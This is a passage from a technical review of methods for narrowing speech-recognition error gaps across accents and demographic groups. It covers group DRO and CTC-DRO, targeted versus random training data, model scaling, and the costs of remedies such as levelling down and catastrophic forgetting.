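In practice, the method gives each group a weight, q_g, and minimises the weighted sum q₁L₁ + … + q_K L_K. This has the same form as the objective behind oversampling, with the weights in place of the groups' shares of the data. A developer who oversamples chooses the shares in advance, usually from the size of each group. Group DRO keeps adjusting the weights during training according to each group's current loss:

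new q_g = q_g × e^(η L_g) / (q₁ e^(η L₁) + … + q_K e^(η L_K))

The step size, η, controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 2 and 1, and η is 0.1. After one update, the higher-loss group has a weight of 0.525. If the losses stayed the same, that weight would reach 0.73 after ten updates and 0.99 after fifty. Normally the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the losses are about equal. The method needs a group label for every training recording but no labels after training.

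Oversampling can reproduce any fixed set of group weights, so group DRO has to find better weights to have an advantage. The evidence that it does is mixed and comes mostly from images and text. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO beat equal sampling from every group on worst-group accuracy, by 3 to 6 percentage points in two image tasks and by 13 in a text task.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on four tasks. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with equal sampling and 80.5% with group DRO. The whole difference between the last two came from the same text task, in which a program judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Both averaged 81.3% on the other three.

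Group DRO also shares a weakness with heavier weighting. Once a network fits every training example, all the groups' losses are close to zero, which leaves almost no differences for the weights to correct. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. When the networks fitted the training photographs perfectly, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. When a strong penalty on large parameter values prevented a perfect fit, it was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

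### Why the loss can mislead in speech

Group DRO assumes that a higher loss means worse recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption often fails for connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a widely used loss in speech recognition. CTC divides a recording into short slices, which can be lined up with the transcript in many ways. The probability of each alignment is the product of the probabilities for its slices, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the sum over all possible alignments.

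Longer recordings usually have a higher loss because the calculation multiplies more probabilities together. If the network gives the right output a probability of 0.95 in every slice, a single alignment contributes a loss of about 5.1 over 100 slices and about 10.3 over 200. Longer recordings also have more possible alignments, but this usually offsets only part of the increase. A group whose recordings tend to be long can therefore have a high loss even when its transcripts are accurate. In Bartelds and colleagues' experiments with several languages, group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, even though it was among the best recognised.

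Noise and other differences between recordings can also keep a group's loss high however much the network trains on it. The update rule then keeps raising that group's weight until the others have almost none. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example, though its four "groups" were prediction tasks on the same audio, not speakers. The tasks' losses differed by less than 2%, yet without a penalty for uneven weights, one task had a weight of 1 and the others 0. With the penalty, the weights ranged from 0.23 to 0.28.

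Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem, so Bartelds and colleagues made two other changes. They compared groups using batches with about the same total duration of audio, and they replaced η L_g in the update rule with

η L_g / (q_g + α)

A group's weight now grows more slowly the larger it already is. In the example with losses of 2 and 1, the weights would settle at 0.7 and 0.3 with an α of 0.1, whereas the original rule would push them towards 1 and 0.

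Bartelds and colleagues tested this on five sets of six languages, using two pretrained models and, for two of the sets, additional training data. They measured the character error rate in the worst-recognised language. Ordinary group DRO increased this rate relative to standard training in 7 of 14 comparisons and increased the average error rate in all 14. The modified version, CTC-DRO, reduced the worst-language rate in every comparison, by up to 47%, and the average in 13. In one case, the error rate for Cantonese was 66.9% with standard training, 105.4% with group DRO and 48.1% with CTC-DRO.

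In ten of the comparisons, every language had one hour of training data, so balancing the data would have changed nothing. CTC-DRO still helped, which is good evidence that weighting languages by their loss can do more than equalising the data. But Bartelds and colleagues did not test accents, which differ from one another far less than languages do.

### An experiment with 26 accents

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, applied group DRO to accents directly. Despite the title, "prompting" here means adding fairness terms to the objective. They fine-tuned five sizes of Whisper and two of SeamlessM4T, a speech and translation model from Meta, on recorded conversations between speakers with 26 accents of English. The whole collection contains only 40 hours of speech. They compared five objectives:

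- Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all recordings.
- Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst accent group.
- Spectral decoupling adds a penalty on the size of the network's raw output scores, to discourage overconfident predictions. It does not use accent labels.
- Invariant risk minimisation penalises a model whose outputs would need a different adjustment for each group.
- The combined objective is a weighted sum of the other four, in which the ordinary and group DRO terms have by far the largest weights.

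The table gives the average WER across the 26 accents, followed by the difference in percentage points between the worst and best accents.

| Objective | Whisper-large | SeamlessM4T-large | SeamlessM4T-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% / 114.0 | 65.3% / 52.7 | 67.2% / 42.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% / 30.1 | 29.4% / 43.3 | 40.5% / 50.8 |
| Group DRO | 33.3% / 37.6 | 28.1% / 36.0 | 26.8% / 38.2 |
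| Spectral decoupling | 35.7% / 31.5 | 26.3% / 28.5 | 28.3% / 34.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 38.3% / 53.2 | 32.8% / 48.6 | 36.3% / 48.7 |
| Combined | 24.1% / 30.8 | 27.1% / 37.6 | 29.0% / 29.0 |

Most of the improvement for Whisper-large came from ordinary fine-tuning on accented speech, which more than halved the average WER and removed almost three-quarters of the gap between the best and worst accents. Group DRO alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. The combined objective lowered the average WER by 2.6 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but left a slightly wider gap.

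The combined objective gave a lower average WER than ordinary fine-tuning for all seven models, but it narrowed the gap between accents for only three. Group DRO alone raised average WER for every size of Whisper and lowered it for both sizes of SeamlessM4T. Swain and colleagues conclude that their approach makes recognition fairer, but their figures support only the more limited claim that it makes recognition more accurate on average and sometimes more even across accents.

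These gaps are also unstable measures because each depends on just two of the 26 accents, and with so little speech per accent, one or two difficult speakers could determine the worst result. Swain and colleagues also do not compare their objectives with oversampling the worst-recognised accents, so we can't tell from the experiment which approach works better for accents.

### What each approach requires

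A cohort input requires a known or predicted group label whenever someone speaks, while oversampling and pseudo-labelling do not. Meta's clusters avoid the need for this label, but the developer has to run every training recording through a separate voice model. Group DRO needs a group label on every training recording, whereas pseudo-labelling only needs a way to find enough of the underserved group's speech. All the methods in this section also require control over the network or its training procedure, but a company that fine-tunes a recogniser through a supplier's service may be able to change only the data.

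Both approaches need transcribed test speech with group labels to choose good settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, and it fell as much with simple balancing as with group DRO.

Changing the model or objective requires no new recordings and no teacher model, so it cannot pass on a teacher's mistakes, but it also adds no new voices. Sagawa and colleagues found that a good fit to the training data carries over less well to new data for small groups. In a task with photographs of birds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and new photographs for the smallest group, which had 56 examples, and by only 1.0 point for the largest. Giving a few speakers a heavy weight therefore carries the same risk of memorisation as repeating their recordings.

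## Whether targeted data helps more than additional data of any kind

If recognisers fail on a group because they trained on too little of its speech, 1,000 extra hours from that group should help it more than 1,000 extra hours from anyone else. But if most speech is useful to all speakers, it matters little who supplies the extra hours, and developers could collect whatever is cheapest. A second team at Amazon compared targeted with untargeted data, which the company's oversampling experiment did not do.

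### A group's own data and everyone's data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula that allows for both possibilities. The error for group g is approximately

σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from everyone, including the group. The first term shrinks only when the group's own data grows, while the second shrinks when anyone's does. The third, δ_g, is a floor that no amount of data lowers. It might come from noisy recordings, for example, or from mistakes in the test transcripts. The exponents p and q set how quickly the returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.5, it takes four times as much data to halve a term.

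Suppose a group supplies 100 of the 10,000 hours in a training set and has a word error rate (WER) of 12%, of which 4 points are the floor. The developer then adds 30,000 hours. If the new hours come from users at random, the group's data and the total both grow fourfold, to 400 and 40,000 hours. If the developer instead targets the group and collects 800 of the new hours from it, the group will have 900 hours. The table shows the result for three kinds of group, with p and q both set to 0.5.

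| What lowers the group's WER | σ² | τ² | WER before | With random data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's speech | 0 | 800 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 30 | 500 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Only the group's own speech | 80 | 0 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% |

In the middle row, for instance, the WER starts at 30/√100 + 500/√10,000 + 4 = 12%, and targeted data lowers it to 30/√900 + 500/√40,000 + 4 = 7.5%. Random data brings all three groups to 8.0%, so a developer who has added only random data needs a second training run, with targeted data, to tell which kind of group it is dealing with.

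Rolf and colleagues also derive the shares that minimise the average error over all users. If γ_g is the group's share of users and p is the same for every group, its share of the training data should be proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

When the groups differ only in size, this is the temperature sampling rule with T = p + 1. If p is 0.5, a group that makes up 0.8% of users should supply about 4% of the training data. So even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should oversample small groups somewhat, because the first examples from any group help the most.

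Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, none of which contains speech. The relative importance of a group's own data and the total amount of data varied widely. In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, each group's error depended almost entirely on its own data. In predicting ratings from book reviews, the total mattered more. The estimates were also unstable. When they used 5,000 reviews to estimate the best mixture for a new set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten attempts.

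The formula also assumes that extra data never hurts, but they found a case where it did. Of 16,965 photographs of skin lesions, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out of training raised the score for detecting cancer in the other studies' photographs from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Amazon's comparison of targeted and random speech

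The closest test in speech recognition is by Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation*. They first used 1,100 hours of requests to Amazon's voice assistant to find places with high word error rates. A program split the users in half by longitude or latitude, whichever gave the larger difference in word error rate. It then split each half in the same way, and continued until a further split would have left fewer than 1,500 devices in a region. This produced 126 regions.

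The training speech came from a separate collection of 47,000 hours. Trinh and colleagues trained a base model on 10,000 hours drawn at random, then made two more sets of 10,000 hours from the remaining 37,000. They filled the targeted set with speech from the region with the highest WER, then the next highest, and so on, which took 35 regions. They drew the other set at random. The table gives changes relative to the base model.

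| Training | Worst region's WER | Best region's WER | Overall WER | Variance between regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, base and targeted sets | −2.3% | +0.2% | −1.0% | −5.3% |
| From scratch, base and random sets | −0.9% | −7.3% | −2.1% | −12.3% |
| Base model fine-tuned on targeted set | −2.9% | −4.6% | −1.1% | −5.3% |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | −3.2% | −5.8% | −1.3% | −7.9% |

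The first two rows are the fair comparison because they differ only in which speech was chosen. Targeted data helped the worst region more, but random data helped users overall about twice as much as targeted data did. Rolf and colleagues' formula gives this pattern when a group's results depend on both its own data and everyone's data.

Whether targeted or random data made recognition more equal depends on the measure. Random data reduced the variance between regions by more than twice as much as targeted data. Part of that reduction comes from the lower error rates themselves, because variance scales with their square. WER fell by an average of 2.3% with random data, and if it had fallen by that percentage in every region, the variance would have dropped by about 4.5% even though the relative gaps stayed the same. But the ratio of the worst region's WER to the best region's rose by about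 7% with random data and fell by 2.5% with targeted data. Random data seems to have brought the middle regions closer together while the best region moved further ahead of the worst.

The figures for single regions are also much less reliable than the overall ones. The test set had 125 hours of speech, or about one hour per region. If an hour contains 9,000 words and the WER is 10%, the difference between a 2.3% and a 0.9% improvement is about 13 errors. Trinh and colleagues give no margins of error, so the advantage of targeting in the worst region could be due to chance.

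The two added sets shared 2,800 hours, about as many as expected by chance. The 35 high-error regions supplied 10,000 of the 37,000 remaining hours, or 27%, so a random draw of 10,000 hours should include about 2,700 from them. The experiment therefore compared adding 10,000 hours from high-error regions with adding 2,800, which probably made targeting look less effective than if the random set had contained only speech from other regions.

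The overlap also shows that these regions were not short of data. If they made up 27% of the base set too, they already had about 2,700 hours in it. The targeted set increased that almost fivefold, but the worst region's WER fell by only 2.3%, so scarcity is unlikely to be the main reason for these regions' errors. The result applies less to a group like Amazon's bottom cohort, which had under 1% of the training data.

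### Elastic weight consolidation

Trinh and colleagues' own proposal was a way to fine-tune on the targeted set without harming recognition elsewhere. Fine-tuning on a few regions can overwrite what the model learned from the others. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to the original task:

L(θ) = L_ASR(θ) + (λ/2) × [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + …]

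L_ASR is the ordinary loss on the new speech, each θ is a parameter and each θ* is its value before fine-tuning. F measures the parameter's importance. The developer calculates it by squaring the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter and averaging the result over many examples. With λ at 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.0005 if its importance is 0.1. The model can therefore adapt to the new regions mainly by changing the parameters that matter least for other speakers. Once the developer has the importance scores, fine-tuning does not require the original recordings, which the developer may have deleted or may not be allowed to reuse.

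Fine-tuning with the penalty reduced WER by 3.2% in the worst region, the best result for that region, and by 1.3% overall. Fine-tuning on the same speech without the penalty reduced WER by 2.9% and 1.1%, so the penalty contributed little. Trinh and colleagues suggest that there was little forgetting to prevent, because they used a low learning rate and the base model had already been trained on speech from these regions. They did not try other values of λ.

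They also compare the 3.2% with the 0.9% from random data, but the two results differ in training method as well as data. The 3.2% comes from fine-tuning and the 0.9% from training from scratch, and they did not fine-tune a model on the random set.

Two further runs suggest that pronunciation was only part of the gap between regions. When Trinh and colleagues froze the part of the network that processes sound, fine-tuning lowered the worst region's WER by 1.4% and the variance between regions by 1.8%. When they froze the part that predicts the next piece of text, the worst region's WER fell by 1.3%, but the variance rose by 1.8%. They conclude that differences in words and grammar contribute much of the disparity between regions.

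### Smaller budgets and more distant varieties

Targeting looks more worthwhile when a developer can afford to transcribe only a little speech. *DITTO* (2021) describes a method that starts from 20 untranscribed recordings of a target accent and searches a large mixed pool for similar recordings. Adapting a recogniser to the accent this way took about 20 to 35% as much transcription as random selection. A random sample of a mixed pool contains mostly other accents, so much of the money spent transcribing it does little for the target group.

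The benefit of targeted data also depends on how far the variety is from the speech the recogniser was trained on. *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an experiment by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole. Whisper-large had a WER of 89% on Patois. Whisper-medium, which is about half the size, reached 30% after fine-tuning on a Patois collection of about 43 hours, a result that no plausible amount of extra American speech would have produced.

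Madden and colleagues also fitted a formula for the WER on Patois, in which M is the size of the model and D the amount of Patois data:

WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

*TRIDENT* concludes from this that more data helps more than a larger model. But the exponents are almost equal. Doubling the data lowers the WER by 17%, and doubling the model size lowers it by 16%. The practical argument for more data is that doubling 43 hours costs little, while a model twice the size costs more each time it runs.

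For accents that a developer has not collected at all, the number of speakers in the training data seems to matter more than which accents they have. Yong and colleagues trained recognisers on five hours of American speech and tested them on six second-language accents. The models got 17.3% of characters wrong when the five hours came from five speakers, and 15.7% when they came from fifteen. The pattern was the same in Spanish and much stronger in Mandarin. This may be one reason that Amazon's random set, which drew on users in every region, did so well overall.

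*PAREDA* makes a related comparison between fine-tuning Whisper on one accent and on three together. The smallest model had a WER of 11.9% on Indian-accented speech after training on all three accents and 12.6% after training on the Indian accent alone. Whisper-medium, however, generally did better with a single accent. These results are weak evidence for either side because the dataset has only one speaker per accent and the combined training set was larger.

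### Whether larger models make targeting unnecessary

Developers who rely on scale hope that bigger models trained on more speech will close accent gaps without targeting. Swain and colleagues give this some support. Among the Whisper models they fine-tuned, larger ones had lower error rates with every training objective, and the choice of objective made less difference.

Ginjala and colleagues tested the idea more directly, on models not adapted to particular accents. Their 2026 benchmark covers nine models, including three families in more than one size. The table gives the ratio of the worst group's WER to the best group's, for six accents in Common Voice and seven ethnic groups in Fair-Speech.

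| Family | Parameters | Accent ratio | Ethnicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 to 1.7 billion | 2.72 to 1.82 | 3.68 to 3.03 |
| Whisper | 0.24 to 0.76 to 1.5 billion | 3.23 to 3.15 to 5.34 | 4.04 to 3.28 to 3.13 |
| Granite-Speech | 2 to 8 billion | 3.30 to 3.74 | 2.53 to 2.28 |

Larger models transcribed Black speakers more accurately in all three families. Between the smallest and largest models, their WER fell from 18.6% to 10.2% in Whisper, from 11.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3-ASR and from 13.4% to 12.1% in Granite-Speech. But Black speakers still had the highest WER of any ethnic group in all nine models. The difference from white speakers was larger than the margin of error in every model except Whisper-large-v3.

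The accent gap narrowed only in Qwen3-ASR, mostly because WER fell from 11.1% to 7.8% for Indian accents and from 9.6% to 8.0% for African accents. It also narrowed slightly because WER for Canadian accents, which was the lowest in the smaller model, rose from 4.1% to 4.6%.

Whisper-large-v3 did worse on Indian-accented speech than Whisper-small, a model one-sixth its size. The breakdown of errors shows why.

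| Model | WER, Indian accents | Inserted words | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 17.6% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Whisper-medium | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

The largest model misheard or missed fewer words, but it added many that speakers had not said. About 43% of the additions came from loops in which the model repeated a phrase. Another 48% were words that fitted the grammar of the sentence, and 9% changed the meaning. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The model rarely added words for American speakers (just under 1%). The test had only 511 recordings with Indian accents, so long loops in a few of them could account for much of the increase. Even so, a reader who saw only the total WER might conclude that the model needed more Indian-accented speech to recognise the accent, when its main fault was inventing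 text.

Granite-Speech shows that it matters which part of a model grows. Both versions use the same component to process sound, but the larger one has a bigger language model. In the larger version, WER rose from 10.0% to 16.1% for African accents and from 10.4% to 12.9% for Indian ones. Ginjala and colleagues think the sound component compresses the recording so heavily that it discards details of pronunciation, which a bigger language model cannot recover. They acknowledge that the model families also differ in training data, so their benchmark can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of design.

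Training on more languages does not reliably help accents either. Metzger and colleagues examined cases where a newer system did worse than an older one. On one set of short sentences, WER in these cases rose by an average of 14.1 percentage points for English speakers with an Nkore accent, from Uganda, and 2.7 points for mainstream American speakers. The largest increase was with MMS, a Meta model for more than 1,000 languages, whose WER for the Nkore speakers was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper. *Omnilingual ASR*, the newest model in the comparison, was 15.4 points worse on unscripted Korean-accented English than a model released four months earlier. These systems came from different companies and differ in many ways besides scale, but developers can't count on the next large model to serve a particular accent better.

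### Gaps that a group's share of the data does not explain

Some results in Ginjala and colleagues' benchmark are hard to explain by a scarcity of data. Whisper-large-v3's WER was almost three times as high for white Americans as for Asian Americans, and OpenAI is unlikely to have had less speech from white Americans. Among four age groups, speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER with Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) but the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%), on the same recordings. Swain and colleagues found a difference of nearly 20 points between Romanian and Italian accents of English, although the two languages are closely related. With so few speakers per accent, the difference could reflect individual voices or recording conditions.

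Two studies from 2026 examined the inside of speech networks to find where the gaps begin. Both focus on networks that learn general features of sound from untranscribed recordings before they are trained to transcribe. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple recogniser on the signals from each layer of such networks. Because this recogniser could learn little by itself, they attribute differences between groups to the underlying network.

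Non-native speakers and children had higher error rates from the first layer onwards. The gaps grew in later layers as overall recognition improved, and were close to their largest in the layers that were best for transcription. A network trained only on 7,000 hours of French showed the same disadvantage for non-native speakers of English, so an excess of native English speech in the network's training data can't explain it. But the simple recogniser did train on English, so an imbalance in that data could have contributed.

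Fine-tuning the networks to transcribe English reduced errors but left the gaps almost unchanged. Herron and colleagues conclude that bias becomes fixed in the first stage of training and is difficult to remove later. But they fine-tuned on ordinary Common Voice recordings, not extra speech from the groups with high error rates. The result is evidence against relying on general fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether targeted data would narrow the gaps.

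The second study, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that test. A phoneme is a basic speech sound, such as the "k" in "cold". A network might represent a group's phonemes consistently but in a different place from everyone else's, or it might represent them in the usual place with more scatter. Training on the group's own speech should help in the first case, because a classifier can learn the new location. It should help much less in the second, because the scattered phonemes overlap and no boundary can fully separate them.

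The researchers trained simple phoneme classifiers on one group at a time, or on a balanced mixture with the same number of speakers. Training on a single group rarely helped that group much. Classifiers trained only on children were no better for children than the balanced ones, and African American speakers gained nothing from training on African American speech alone. Asian and Latino speakers gained slightly, mostly in the early layers. The same groups nearly always did best in the layers that recognised phonemes well, whichever group supplied the training data.

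The groups with lower accuracy also had more scattered phonemes. The researchers took 30 examples of each phoneme from each speaker and calculated how far each example lay from the three most similar ones. Children's phonemes were more scattered than adults', and African American speakers' more than white speakers'. This correlation has other possible explanations. The software that marked where each phoneme began and ended may have made more mistakes for these groups, and only 98 speakers had an ethnicity label. The scatter could also arise because the networks were trained on too little of these groups' speech in the first stage. In that case, targeted data would still help, but the developer would have to add it in that stage.

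Outside speech recognition, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on images and text in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, keeping the amount of data fixed while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor its low accuracy consistently predicted whether a larger share would help it. A better predictor was how differently the network already represented examples from the two groups that had the same correct answer.

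They measure this separation on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They prove that if fine-tuning changes only the last layer and the separation is at most ε, changing the mixture can't change a group's accuracy by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if the separation is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, even removing the group from the fine-tuning data altogether could lower its accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. In two large models for chest X-rays, the separation was greater between types of image than between men and women or between ethnic groups. As predicted, balancing the types of image raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and balancing by gender or ethnicity made little difference.

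Alloula and colleagues studied tasks with only two possible answers, which are much simpler than transcription, but their account fits the speech results fairly well. Patois is very different from the English in Whisper's training data, and Ulster Irish differs markedly from the other Irish dialects. Both gained a great deal from their own data. Amazon's high-error regions, where many people presumably speak much like users elsewhere, gained little. Before paying for new recordings, a developer could measure how far an existing recogniser separates two accents, though this would require some transcribed speech from both groups.

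## What the remedies cost other speakers

Amazon and Google both said their remedies did little or no harm to other speakers. Dheram and colleagues say in their abstract that they narrowed the gap between Amazon's two cohorts without lowering overall accuracy. Google's *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* claims in its abstract to have narrowed the gap with no loss for speakers of mainstream American English. The error rates in the two papers only partly support these claims.

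### How much of a narrower gap comes from levelling down

A relative gap narrows when the bottom cohort's word error rate (WER) falls, but also when the top cohort's rises. If B₀ and T₀ are the two cohorts' error rates before a change and B₁ and T₁ are the rates after it, the narrowing has two parts:

B₀/T₀ − B₁/T₁ = (B₀ − B₁)/T₀ + B₁ × (1/T₀ − 1/T₁)

The reduction in the gap can be split into the amount it would have narrowed if the top cohort's word error rate (WER) had stayed the same, and the amount due to levelling down, where that cohort's WER rises.

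Amazon published percentage changes instead of error rates, but those are enough for the calculation. With the top cohort's original WER set at 100, oversampling lowered the bottom cohort's from 156.3 to 148.5 and raised the top cohort's to 101.6. If the top cohort had stayed at 100, the gap would have fallen from 56.3% to 48.5%. It actually fell to 46.2%. So 7.8 of the 10.1 points came from better recognition for the bottom cohort, and about 2.3 came from worse recognition for everyone else. These are calculations from the published percentages, not results that Dheram and colleagues report. (Their conclusion also says that both of their methods brought the gap below 40%, which is true of the cohort input but not of oversampling.)

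Average accuracy appears to have got worse. The bottom cohort made up only 0.8% of the population, so if everyone speaks to the assistant equally often, the average WER went from

0.008 × 156.3 + 0.992 × 100 = 100.5

to

0.008 × 148.5 + 0.992 × 101.6 = 102.0

That is a rise of about 1.5%. For each error that bottom-cohort speakers avoided, other speakers got about 25 new ones. If s is the bottom cohort's share of speakers, the average falls only when s × 7.8 is greater than (1 − s) × 1.6. The break-even share is 1.6 / (7.8 + 1.6), or about 17%.

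The 1.6% rise is uncertain. Every percentage in Amazon's results would follow from error rates of 10.0% for the bottom cohort and 6.4% for the top before oversampling, and 9.5% and 6.5% after it. If those are the real rates rounded to one decimal place, the top cohort's WER could have risen by anything from almost nothing to almost 0.2 percentage points, or about 3%. Amazon's claim about overall accuracy might therefore be true, but its published figures are evidence against it.

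### Google's comparison of training regions

Google fine-tuned its recogniser on its southern and metropolitan recordings of African American English (AAE) separately as well as together. On the main test, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Recordings | Comparison group's WER | AAE WER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Metropolitan only | 5.5 million | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
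| Southern only | 3 million | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| All selected data | 8.5 million | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.5% |

The model trained on the southern recordings had the smallest gap, but both groups had lower error rates with a model trained on all the data. The southern model's gap narrowed by 14.1 percentage points, 6.4 of which came from a rise in the comparison group's error rate. If that rate had stayed at 5.2%, the gap would have been 17.3 points.

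On the metropolitan test, AAE speakers had a WER of 6.4% with all three fine-tuned models. The southern model had the smallest gap, 42.2% against 45.5% for the other two, but only because its WER for the comparison group was higher, at 4.5% instead of 4.4%.

The Google team conclude that location matters when selecting AAE recordings and that adding more data does not help. The claim about location has some support, since the southern set produced a lower AAE error rate than the metropolitan set with about half as many recordings. The claim about more data does not fit the table, because the largest set produced the lowest AAE error rate. All these differences are small enough for rounding to matter.

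The same calculation is possible for the other experiments (the figures are in percentage points of relative gap):

| Experiment | Total narrowing | From fewer errors for the worse-served group | From levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, oversampling | 10.1 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Amazon, cohort input | 17.8 | 15.6 | 2.2 |
| Google, all selected data | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Google, metropolitan only | 8.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
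| Google, southern only | 14.1 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Google, matched phrases, all selected data | 36.5 | 25.0 | 11.5 |

Google's claim that mainstream speakers lose no accuracy holds on the main test for the model trained on all the selected data. On the matched phrases, the same model's word error rate for the comparison group rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. The test is small, so this is only about six or seven extra errors. Because the rates are rounded, the true rise could be anywhere from just above zero to almost 0.2 points.

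For the southern-only model, the break-even formula gives 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.3), so the model would lower the average WER only if AAE speakers made up more than 43% of users. According to the Google paper, over 30 million people use AAE daily, which is about 9% of the US population.

### Why other speakers can lose accuracy

In Amazon's experiment, oversampling cut the top cohort's share of the training data from 99.2% to 91.0%, so its recordings counted for about 8% less in the average loss. That could make a small network slightly less accurate for the top cohort. However, Amazon's recogniser with a cohort input kept the original shares, and its WER for the top cohort also rose by 1.6%, so the smaller share may not explain the rise with oversampling. Variation between training runs or rounding could explain both rises.

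Fine-tuning has a different risk, known as catastrophic forgetting. If the new data contains only one kind of speech, the loss does not penalise the network for getting worse at other kinds.

In *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026) measured forgetting across English accents. They trained a recogniser with 47 million parameters, close in size to Amazon's, on about 350,000 American recordings from Common Voice. They then fine-tuned it on speech from England, Australia, India and Scotland, in that order, and tested the final model on all five accents.

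| Method | US | England | Australia | India | Scotland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.4% | 12.7% | 13.4% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.2% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Replaying 200 old recordings | 17.9% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Averaging old and new parameters | 15.9% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% | 13.7% |
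| Selective updates, 20 old recordings | 15.9% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 10.9% | 13.2% |

Plain fine-tuning raised the WER for American speakers by 2.8 points, but it rose more for Indian speakers. Their WER was 16.0% just after the recogniser had trained on Indian speech. After further training on 10,744 Scottish recordings, it was 22.2%, which was worse than before any fine-tuning. A developer who adapts a recogniser to one underserved accent at a time could therefore undo the improvement for the previous one. The developer would miss this by comparing each accent only with mainstream speech, or by checking only the average, which barely changed.

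### What limits the loss

The simplest precaution is a lower learning rate, which removed the loss for Google's comparison group on the main test. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio* (2026) sorts the more elaborate methods into replaying old data, penalising changes to the network, and training separate modules for new tasks.

Replay mixes some of the old recordings into the new training data. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a component that connects a speech network to a language model and handles 28 languages. Fine-tuning it on Ukrainian alone left the system unable to transcribe most of the original languages. Adding 1,000 recordings from each original language brought their error rates almost back to earlier levels, but raised the WER for Ukrainian from 16.34% to 17.56%.

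The amount of old data needed probably depends on how varied it is. In the accent experiment, replaying 200 recordings prevented only about a fifth of the forgetting, which Vander Eeckt and Van hamme attribute to the variety of speakers, accents and vocabulary in Common Voice. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a recogniser trained on audiobooks on speech with other accents and microphones. WER on the audiobooks rose from 6.4% to 17.0% without replay, but only to 7.6% when they replayed 200 recordings.

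Privacy rules or storage limits may prevent a developer from keeping old recordings. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text models can generate their own replay data. In one test, this completely prevented a small model from forgetting earlier tasks, such as addition and sorting, as it learned new ones. A recogniser outputs text, not audio, so it would need a separate speech synthesiser with voices that cover the accents at risk of being forgotten.

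Another approach is to limit how far the parameters move. Averaging the parameters from before and after fine-tuning requires no old data, and it kept the American WER at 15.9%. But it also undoes part of what the model has just learned. Scottish speakers had a WER of 11.8% with averaging and 10.5% with plain fine-tuning.

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's own method tries to keep only the useful changes. After ordinary fine-tuning, it splits the change to each layer's parameters into simple components and gives each one a weight, g, between 0 and 1:

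new parameters = old parameters + g₁ × component₁ + g₂ × component₂ + …

A short second stage of training sets these weights using the new data and a few old recordings. It adjusts only about 44,000 numbers, fewer than 0.1% of the model's parameters, so a small sample of old speech is enough. With 20 old recordings, this method gave the lowest average WER in the table above. Amazon's elastic weight consolidation also restrains changes to the parameters, but there was little forgetting for it to prevent.

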